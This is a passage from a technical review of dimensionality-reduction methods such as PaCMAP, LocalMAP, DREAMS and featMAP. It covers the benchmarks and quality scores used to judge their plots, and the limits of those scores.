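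A synthetic dataset shows how much structure even PaCMAP can hide. Its 125 small clusters, each with 500 points in 50 dimensions, form 25 medium groups of five clusters, which in turn form five large groups of five medium groups. Typical distances are about 1,000 units between the centres of large groups, 316 between the centres of medium groups in the same large group, 100 between the centres of small clusters in the same medium group, and 32 between points in the same small cluster.

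All five methods separated the 125 small clusters perfectly. t-SNE and UMAP arranged them almost at random, with triplet accuracies of 0.508 and 0.506, while TriMap reached 0.665 and PaCMAP 0.801. PaCMAP's plot showed related clusters near one another when the groups were coloured, but no method's plot revealed the large or medium groups without colours. An analyst exploring unlabelled data would therefore have missed how the clusters belong together.

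### Sharper clusters and reusable maps

PaCMAP's creators have since worked on two of its other weaknesses. One is that it can merge separate groups. PaCMAP drew six of the ten MNIST digits as two clusters of three digits each, but when run on only the images from one of these clusters, it separated the three digits.

*Dimension Reduction with Locally Adjusted Graphs* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) traces the merging of groups to two causes. Some Euclidean neighbours belong to different groups, and the attraction between them holds those groups together. Each point also has only 20 further pairs, spread over the whole dataset, so with more groups, fewer of these pairs push any two particular groups apart.

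LocalMAP keeps PaCMAP's first two stages, which arrange the overall layout, and changes the last. Every 10 steps, it picks new pairs of non-neighbours that lie near each other in the embedding and repels them, to push adjacent groups apart. It also strengthens the attraction between neighbours that are already close in the embedding and weakens it between those that are far apart. By its formula, the attraction becomes a slight repulsion beyond a distance of 3.

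LocalMAP separated all ten MNIST digits in every run, even from random starting positions. No other method separated them all in any run. With the digits as clusters, LocalMAP's silhouette score was 0.58, compared with 0.54 for PaCMAP, 0.52 for UMAP and 0.35 for t-SNE. On a set of 13,999 cells, LocalMAP scored 0.60 and PaCMAP 0.53. Tuning removes much of the lead over UMAP. When Wang, Sun and colleagues chose UMAP's settings to maximize the silhouette score, UMAP equalled LocalMAP on MNIST and beat it by 0.63 to 0.56 on COIL-20, a set of photographs of 20 objects. Such tuning requires labels, which an analyst exploring new data does not have.

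A higher silhouette score does not show that the picture is more faithful. LocalMAP treats neighbours that are far apart in the embedding as false neighbours and pushes them further apart. This is reasonable for digits, where the labels confirm the separation. If the data form a continuum, such as cells at successive stages of development, the same rule could separate true neighbours.

PaCMAP's other weakness is that, like t-SNE and UMAP, it computes positions only for the points it was given. Parametric versions train a neural network to convert measurements into positions, so they can place new points without starting again. Huang, Wang and Rudin (2024) found in *Navigating the Effect of Parametrization for Dimensionality Reduction* that these versions keep the global structure but lose local detail. On MNIST, the digits merged into dense masses with blurred borders, and adding hidden layers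 beyond three helped little.

They attribute the blurring to weak repulsion between non-neighbours. Their remedy, ParamRepulsor, selects mid-near pairs as PaCMAP does, but repels them. These pairs suit this purpose because they are fairly close but rarely true neighbours. Each point is paired with the second closest of six randomly drawn points, which is a true neighbour only if at least two of the six are. Huang, Wang and Rudin report that ParamRepulsor preserves both local and global structure better than earlier parametric methods and comes close to the best non-parametric ones. Its advantage over the latter is therefore its ability to place new data rather than a more faithful picture of the original data.

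### DREAMS: tying t-SNE to PCA

Two of t-SNE's defenders, Dmitry Kobak and Sebastian Damrich, took a simpler route with Noël Kury. Kury, Kobak and Damrich (2025), in *DREAMS*, add a penalty to t-SNE that grows with the squared distance between each point and its position in a PCA plot:

loss = (1 − λ) · (t-SNE mismatch) + (λ / n) · Σ ‖yᵢ − αỹᵢ‖²

Here yᵢ is the current position of point i, ỹᵢ is its PCA position, and α rescales the PCA plot to the current size of the embedding. With λ = 0 the result is ordinary t-SNE, and with λ = 1 it is PCA. The default λ is 0.15. Initializing t-SNE with PCA influences it only at the beginning, whereas this penalty acts throughout the optimization.

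Kury and colleagues tested DREAMS on eleven real datasets, with every method at its default settings. For local structure, they measured the share of each point's ten nearest neighbours in the data that stayed among its ten nearest in the embedding. This measure is stricter than neighbour accuracy, which checks only labels. For global structure, they measured how well the ranking of distances between 1,000 randomly chosen points in the embedding matched the ranking in the data.

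DREAMS beat PaCMAP on both measures on all eleven datasets. Kury and colleagues also combined the two measures into a single score by rescaling each so that the worst method on a dataset got 0 and the best got 1, then averaging them.

| Dataset | DREAMS | t-SNE (PCA start) | TriMap | PaCMAP | UMAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse cortex cells | 0.88 | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.26 |
| Human genomes | 0.89 | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.31 |
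| Mammoth | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.83 | 0.55 | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| MNIST | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.19 |

Plain t-SNE with a PCA start also had a higher combined score than PaCMAP on all eleven datasets. Wang and colleagues had found the opposite on the Mammoth dataset, where PaCMAP ranked above t-SNE for global structure, but the two comparisons used different scores, settings and starting positions for t-SNE. Each group was testing its own method. Still, PaCMAP's advantage over t-SNE looks much less certain once t-SNE has a good start.

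On MNIST, DREAMS did no better than t-SNE, probably because the digits have little global structure to preserve. On CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs, it preserved more global structure but clearly less local structure. It is also slower than most competing methods. Errors in its reference layout carry over into its own layout, and on cells from worm embryos, using MDS instead of PCA as the reference raised the combined score from 0.62 to 0.83. PaCMAP can find a layout without such a reference, which may help where PCA and MDS both fail.

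The combined score is also relative, so a value near 1 means only that a method came close to the best of those tested. DREAMS scored 0.88 on the mouse cortex cells, combining much of t-SNE's local structure with much of PCA's global structure, but it kept only 37% of the ten nearest neighbours.

### A limit that applies to every method

Some of this loss may be unavoidable. Snoeck, Bergam and Verma (2025), in *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualization*, represent a dataset as a graph whose edges join neighbouring points. An embedding preserves the graph if, for some distance r, all neighbours are less than r apart and all non-neighbours are at least αr apart. With α = 1, a reader could recover every neighbourhood by drawing a circle of radius r around each point. A smaller α allows some non-neighbours to be closer together than some neighbours.

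This is difficult, for example, when a hub has many neighbours and none of them are neighbours of one another. With α = 1, they must all lie within r of the hub but at least r apart. A plane has room for only five such points, so a hub with more neighbours requires more dimensions.

Snoeck and colleagues prove that for almost all graphs with n points, the number of dimensions needed grows at least in proportion to log n, even when α is small and whatever kind of distance the embedding uses. For Euclidean distance and α = 1, it is at least about n/15, which means more than 600 dimensions for 10,000 points.

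"Almost all" here means almost all possible graphs, counted equally. In a typical one, each point is a neighbour of about half the others, whereas visualization methods usually consider 10 to 30 neighbours. Snoeck and colleagues therefore also studied random graphs in which every point has the same small number of neighbours. The required dimension still grows with n, but their proven minimum grows slightly more slowly, in proportion to log n / log log n. With 10 neighbours per point and α = 1, their general formula rules out a plane only above roughly 50 million points. The formula covers every kind of distance, so a result specific to the plane might apply to much smaller datasets.

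Even in random graphs with planted clusters, the required dimension usually still grows with log n. The main exception is when all members of a cluster are neighbours of one another and α is at most 1. The lower bound then depends on the number of clusters instead.

Measured data are not random graphs, and some neighbour graphs fit easily into a plane, including chains, rings and separate groups in which all points are neighbours of one another. In the theorems, an embedding fails if it misplaces even one pair, so they do not establish how many neighbours a good picture must lose. They also do not rule out a picture that shows the main clusters correctly, because such a picture can still get some neighbourhoods wrong.

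## How can a user check a picture, choose its settings and explain its layout?

Every method introduces errors, so a user needs to know which ones a particular picture contains. The usual check is a score that compares the embedding with the original data. Dozens of such scores exist, and they differ mainly in whether they compare labels, neighbour rankings or distances.

### Labels, ranks and distances

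Like neighbour accuracy, centroid triplet accuracy relies on labels. Wang and colleagues used it alongside random triplets as a coarser measure. Each labelled group is replaced with its centre, the average position of its members. The score is the share of triplets of centres whose distances have the same order in the data and the embedding. It tests how the groups are arranged but does not test anything inside them.

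Trustworthiness and continuity compare neighbour ranks in the data and the embedding, and need no labels. Trustworthiness penalizes false neighbours, which are points among the k nearest in the embedding but not in the data. Each one adds its rank in the data minus k to the penalty. With k = 10, a false neighbour that is 12th nearest in the data adds 2, and one that is 500th nearest adds 490. Rescaling the total gives a score of at most 1, where 1 means no false neighbours. The score falls when the embedding piles separate groups on top of one another. Continuity penalizes missing neighbours in the same way, so it falls when the embedding tears a group apart.

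Stress compares the distances themselves. With D for the distance between two points in the data and d for their distance in the embedding, a widely used version is

normalized stress = Σ (D − d)² / Σ D²

Despite its name, this number changes when someone merely enlarges the plot. Smelser, Miller and Kobourov (2024), in *"Normalized Stress" is Not Normalized*, demonstrated this with three embeddings, one of them random. Beyond a scale of 9, the random one had the best score. The reason becomes visible when every d is multiplied by a factor s:

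1 − 2s · ΣDd / ΣD² + s² · Σd² / ΣD²

*How Scale Breaks "Normalized Stress" and KL Divergence* (2025) explains that this curve starts at 1 for s = 0, falls to a minimum and then rises without limit. A plot that reproduces every distance exactly has a stress of 0. Doubling its size makes every distance wrong by its original length, so the stress rises to 1, the same as if all the points lay on a single spot. At very large scales the last term dominates, so the plot whose distances were smallest before scaling has the lowest stress, regardless of how well it represents the data.

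The units of a t-SNE or UMAP plot have no meaning, so comparing methods by raw stress partly compares the sizes of their plots. Rescaling each plot to the size that minimizes its stress corrects for this. From here on, "stress" means the square root of that minimum value.

### What ranks cannot detect

Trustworthiness, continuity and random triplet accuracy depend only on the order of distances. Bergam and colleagues create impostor datasets by adding a constant to every squared distance, which weakens the clusters but keeps that order. A given plot therefore gets the same three scores whether it is compared with the original data or the impostor. Its neighbour accuracy is also the same, since that depends only on the plot and the labels.

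Stress can reveal a change in distances even when their order stays the same. Four points at the corners of a rectangle, 1 unit wide and 10 units long, form two clear pairs, and a plot that draws the rectangle exactly has zero stress. Adding 300 to every squared distance lengthens the short sides to 17.3, the long sides to 20 and the diagonals to just over 20. The pairs have almost disappeared from the data, but the order of the distances is the same. The stress of the unchanged plot rises to 0.46.

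A user cannot tell from a high stress value which distances are wrong. Stress also penalizes a plot for leaving out the constant, even when the constant is only noise and should be left out.

### High scores for misleading pictures

Wang and colleagues observed that methods designed to favour global structure tend to do better on random triplet accuracy, which fits the impression their plots give. But this agreement for ordinary methods does not guarantee that a high-scoring plot is good. Machado, Behrisch and Telea (2025) tested this in *Necessary but not Sufficient* by building misleading plots that score well.

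They first trained a neural network to predict each point's score from its measurements and its position in an existing plot. They then trained a second network to place the points so that the predicted score was high. This network had to imitate the existing plot for the first 10 rounds of training but could depart from it afterwards. Finally, a standard graph-drawing algorithm spread the points out to make the result look more natural.

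Machado and colleagues applied this procedure to six datasets and four methods: t-SNE, UMAP, MDS and Isomap, a relative of MDS that measures distances along a neighbour graph. They targeted four neighbourhood scores, each alone and all together, at four neighbourhood sizes. They ran 480 experiments in total and computed 17 measures in each.

Many fakes scored almost as well as the originals, and some scored better. One fake of an Isomap plot of MNIST showed no meaningful pattern, yet its trustworthiness was 0.910, compared with 0.763 for the original. Another fake arranged the digits in a symmetrical dumbbell, a shape that the data do not have. Its neighbourhood hit, the share of a point's neighbours that have the same label as the point, was 0.425, slightly higher than the original's 0.419.

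The next table compares a t-SNE plot of MNIST with a fake that targeted trustworthiness, before the graph-drawing step.

| Measure | t-SNE plot | Fake |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthiness | 0.951 | 0.935 |
| Continuity | 0.934 | 0.903 |
| Correlation of distances | 0.711 | 0.725 |
| Share of true neighbours | 0.444 | 0.338 |
| Neighbourhood hit | 0.855 | 0.675 |
| Share of points closest to their own group's centre | 0.804 | 0.515 |

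A user who checked only the first three measures would have accepted the fake. Machado and colleagues therefore recommend combining measures of different kinds. No single measure exposed every fake, but a low score is still a good reason to reject a plot.

Machado and colleagues built these fakes deliberately, and they consider it unlikely, though possible, that an ordinary method would produce one. The procedure also worked poorly on a dataset with only 57 dimensions. They did not test whether people would draw wrong conclusions from the fakes, but they give indirect evidence that people might. A separate measure of how compact and well separated the clusters look often differed widely between the original and the fake.

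### One radius for all points

Three methods proposed in 2026 are intended to measure what the usual scores miss. Takaeda (2026), in *A Fixed-Radius Distance-Band Benchmark for Dimensionality-Reduction Fidelity*, objects that trustworthiness and continuity are based on each point's k nearest neighbours, which may lie within a tiny radius in a dense region and a large one in a sparse region. The cutoff is also abrupt, because when k is 10, the tenth neighbour counts fully and the eleventh not at all, even if they are almost equally far away.

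Takaeda instead uses one radius for the whole dataset. In clustered data, the first peak in a histogram of all pairwise distances comes mostly from pairs within the same group, and Takaeda sets the radius at the dip after that peak. It then scores the plot by the rank correlation between distances in the data and in the plot, once for pairs within the radius and once for all pairs. Rank correlation ignores the size of distances, so Takaeda also measures how much the tightest cluster shrinks relative to the whole plot.

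The benchmark covers eight methods on five artificial datasets, each with 1,000 points in 768 dimensions and a high level of noise. One dataset combines a dense core, a uniform region and a sparse shell. Five of the methods produced these results on it:

| Method | Correlation, all pairs | Correlation, near pairs | Shrinkage of the core | Trustworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCC | 0.820 | −0.028 | 93 | 0.603 |
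| toorPIA | 0.815 | 0.312 | 0.44 | 0.627 |
| PCA | 0.699 | 0.093 | 0.73 | 0.628 |
| DREAMS | 0.585 | 0.363 | 0.24 | 0.776 |
| t-SNE | 0.300 | 0.260 | 0.22 | 0.773 |

The plot draws the core too small if shrinkage is above 1 and too large if it is below 1. PCC, a method that maximizes the correlation between distances in the data and distances in the plot, had the best overall correlation but shrank the core almost to a point.

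DREAMS had the highest near-pair correlation on all five datasets, but it placed outliers among the ordinary clusters. For pairs that included an outlier, its correlation was 0.055, compared with 0.649 for toorPIA.

toorPIA, a closed-source commercial method, ranked first on four of the five datasets. Takaeda works for the company that sells it and discloses this. The company has published the coordinates, so outsiders can recompute the scores, but they cannot regenerate the coordinates without access to its service. The ranking also depends on Takaeda's choice of datasets and scoring rules, and it may not carry over to real data.

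The argument against neighbour ranks is convincing for users who want to read distances, but weaker for users who want to know which items most resemble a given one, because that is a question about ranks.

### Gaps and angles

Readers identify clusters by the empty space around them, which scores based on individual points or pairs do not measure directly. Ros, Arleo and Paulovich (2026), in *Measuring Distortion in the Empty Regions of Dimensionality Reduction Scatterplots*, propose the Gap Index for this purpose. It divides the plot into triangles with data points at their corners and no points inside. For each triangle, it compares the share of the total area in the plot, A, with the share that the same three points take up in the data, B:

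deformation = (A − B) / max(A, B)

A triangle that covers 20% of the plot but only 5% of the area in the data has a deformation of 0.75, which means the plot has stretched that gap. The overall index averages the absolute deformations, giving large triangles more weight, and runs from 0 (no distortion) to 1. The user can also colour each triangle to see which gaps to distrust.

Ros and colleagues scattered 2,000 points evenly over a flat sheet in three dimensions. PCA reproduced the sheet, but t-SNE broke it into false clusters. The two plots had nearly the same stress and trustworthiness scores, but the t-SNE plot scored much worse on the Gap Index.

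In another test, they used MDS to plot 5,000 points from a 200-dimensional ball and picked 50 as anchors. They then shifted the other points so that their plotted distances from the anchors came closer to the distances in the data, which opened gaps in the plot. The index rose from 0.444 to 0.745, while the other measures stayed nearly constant. The index takes only about 10 seconds to compute for 250,000 points. However, it cannot detect that a plot has been stretched evenly in one direction, because the shares of area stay the same.

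*Class Angular Distortion Index for Dimensionality Reduction* (Gunaratne, Kobourov and Miller, 2026) uses angles to check whether a plot preserves how groups lie relative to one another. For a point in one group and two points in another, the index compares the angle at the first point in the data with the same angle in the plot. It averages the squared differences between the cosines of these angles, so 0 is best. An angle of 60 degrees drawn as 90 degrees contributes (0.5 − 0)² = 0.25.

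One test dataset consists of five hollow spheres, one inside another. UMAP's plot, which shows separate blobs, got the best silhouette score. A random scatter scored best on a label-based version of trustworthiness and continuity, which treats the spheres as completely overlapping because they share a centre. A plot with concentric rings scored best on the angle index. Of eight cluster measures, only the angle index ranked the random scatter last on all 19 datasets tested.

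The plot with the rings came from AngleEmbedding, which Gunaratne and colleagues built to minimize this same index, so its good scores are not independent evidence. The index also needs labels or a prior clustering, and is of little use if those groups are poor.

Adding a constant to the squared distances changes both indices but not rank scores. As the constant grows, every triangle in the data comes closer to being equilateral, so the areas become equal and the angles approach 60 degrees. Triangles in real high-dimensional data can be nearly equilateral even without an added constant. Ros and colleagues warn that the Gap Index may then mostly reflect how densely the points lie in the plot.

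### Choosing the distance

All these measures, except purely label-based scores, assume that the distance chosen for the original data is correct. Rudin and colleagues' warning about using Euclidean distance on neural network activations therefore applies to the scores as well as the plots. Recent attempts to map the inside of AI models show how much the choice of distance matters.

*Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) examines two models trained on the gene activity of single cells. A sparse autoencoder breaks a model's activations down into features, each with its own direction. UMAP drew these directions as a structureless cloud because nearly all of them were at right angles to one another, with an average cosine similarity of 0.0007. The angles contained almost no information about how the features were related, so the cloud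 was not evidence that they were unrelated. The study therefore linked features that were active together and drew that network instead.

*Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* (2025) applies UMAP to the internal states of the language models GPT-2 and LLaMa, and checks one pattern in the LLaMa plot against the original space. Outliers from two text samples lay almost on top of each other in the plot, but their cosine similarity in the original space was only about 0.08, which means the states were not alike. UMAP had also used cosine similarity to measure closeness, so a difference in measures could not explain the overlap. The outliers came from a single run of UMAP, and another run might produce different ones.

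*Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) interprets its UMAP plots more cautiously, basing its conclusions on large-scale patterns that depend on which points are close together in both the plot and the original space.

### Choosing the settings

A program can also use a score to choose the settings automatically, by running a method with many combinations of settings and keeping the one that scores best. Gunaratne and colleagues tried this with UMAP on the nested spheres. More neighbours generally improved the angle index, and the better plots lined the spheres up from innermost to outermost. No setting showed them nested, so even the best plot was wrong.

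In *Consensus dimension reduction via multi-view learning*, An and Tang (2025) choose settings without using labels. For each setting, they compute the share of each point's k nearest neighbours that the plot keeps, then subtract k / (n − 1), the share expected by chance among n points. With 1,000 points, this correction is 0.01 for k = 10 but 0.5 for k = 500. They repeat the calculation for ten values of k and choose the setting that scores highest most often. This removes some of the user's freedom to pick an attractive plot, but the kind of structure the chosen plot preserves best still depends on the choice of score.

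An and Tang use this rule to tune LoCoMDS, one of two methods that combine many plots into one. The simpler method, CoMDS, measures all pairwise distances in each input plot and fits a single layout to them. It can stretch or shrink the axes to match each input, since the plots may have different scales. LoCoMDS matches only the short distances and pushes the other pairs apart, because long distances in t-SNE and UMAP plots mean little.

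CoMDS and LoCoMDS combine several plots of the same data into one consensus plot. They were tested on nine datasets, ranging from 210 wheat kernels to 1,600 blood cells, with 16 plots combined for each. They were the top two methods for preserving global structure on almost every dataset, and LoCoMDS had the best average rank for local structure. The tests compared them only with other ways of combining plots, so the results do not show that a consensus plot is better than one well-chosen plot.

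A consensus plot can reveal which points' positions depend on the settings. In UMAP plots of the 1,600 blood cells, one memory T cell lay among natural killer cells when the number of neighbours was set to 10 and among T cells when it was set to 100. CoMDS placed it roughly halfway between the two groups, a sign that an analyst should check that cell again. LoCoMDS also put the ambiguous cells between groups, but it moved a cluster of monocytes closer to the T cells than in either UMAP plot.

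Bad inputs can still distort the consensus. When An and Tang added a plot with extreme outliers to two good ones, the correlation between distances in the old and new consensus was 0.975 for LoCoMDS but only 0.527 for CoMDS. If most inputs share an error, both methods will tend to preserve it. This is a risk with t-SNE and UMAP because their similar forces can create the same false clusters.

### Explaining the layout

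Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling High-dimensional Backstage*, reviewed 133 papers on the reliability of dimensionality reduction and found much more work on new methods than on evaluation and interpretation.

*Interpretable Dimensionality Reduction by Feature Preserving Manifold Approximation and Projection* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) introduces featMAP, a method built on UMAP's neighbour graph that tries to link a plot back to the original measurements. For each point, featMAP finds the directions in which its nearest neighbours vary most, much as PCA does for a whole dataset. Each direction is a weighted mixture of the original measurements. featMAP then places these directions in the plane, trying to preserve how they turn from one point to the next, and uses them to position the points.

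The resulting arrows at each point show which measurements change in which direction. featMAP also computes each measurement's importance as the square root of the sum of its squared weights in the main directions. For example, weights of 0.6 and 0.3 in two directions give an importance of about 0.67. For a handwritten 1 from MNIST, the most important pixels traced the edge of the digit, where neighbouring images differ most.

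Yang and colleagues also applied featMAP to adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly so that a classifier misclassifies them. The alteration changed which pixels featMAP rated as important, and they take this change to explain the classifier's mistakes. But featMAP computes importance from how neighbouring images vary, without using the classifier, so this change does not by itself show why the classifier failed.

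Each arrow also describes variation only around a single point. The same direction on the page can stand for different measurements in different parts of the plot, so the plot as a whole still has no meaningful axes. The arrows also do not explain why two distant groups are separate. An analyst has to compare the groups' original measurements to find that out.
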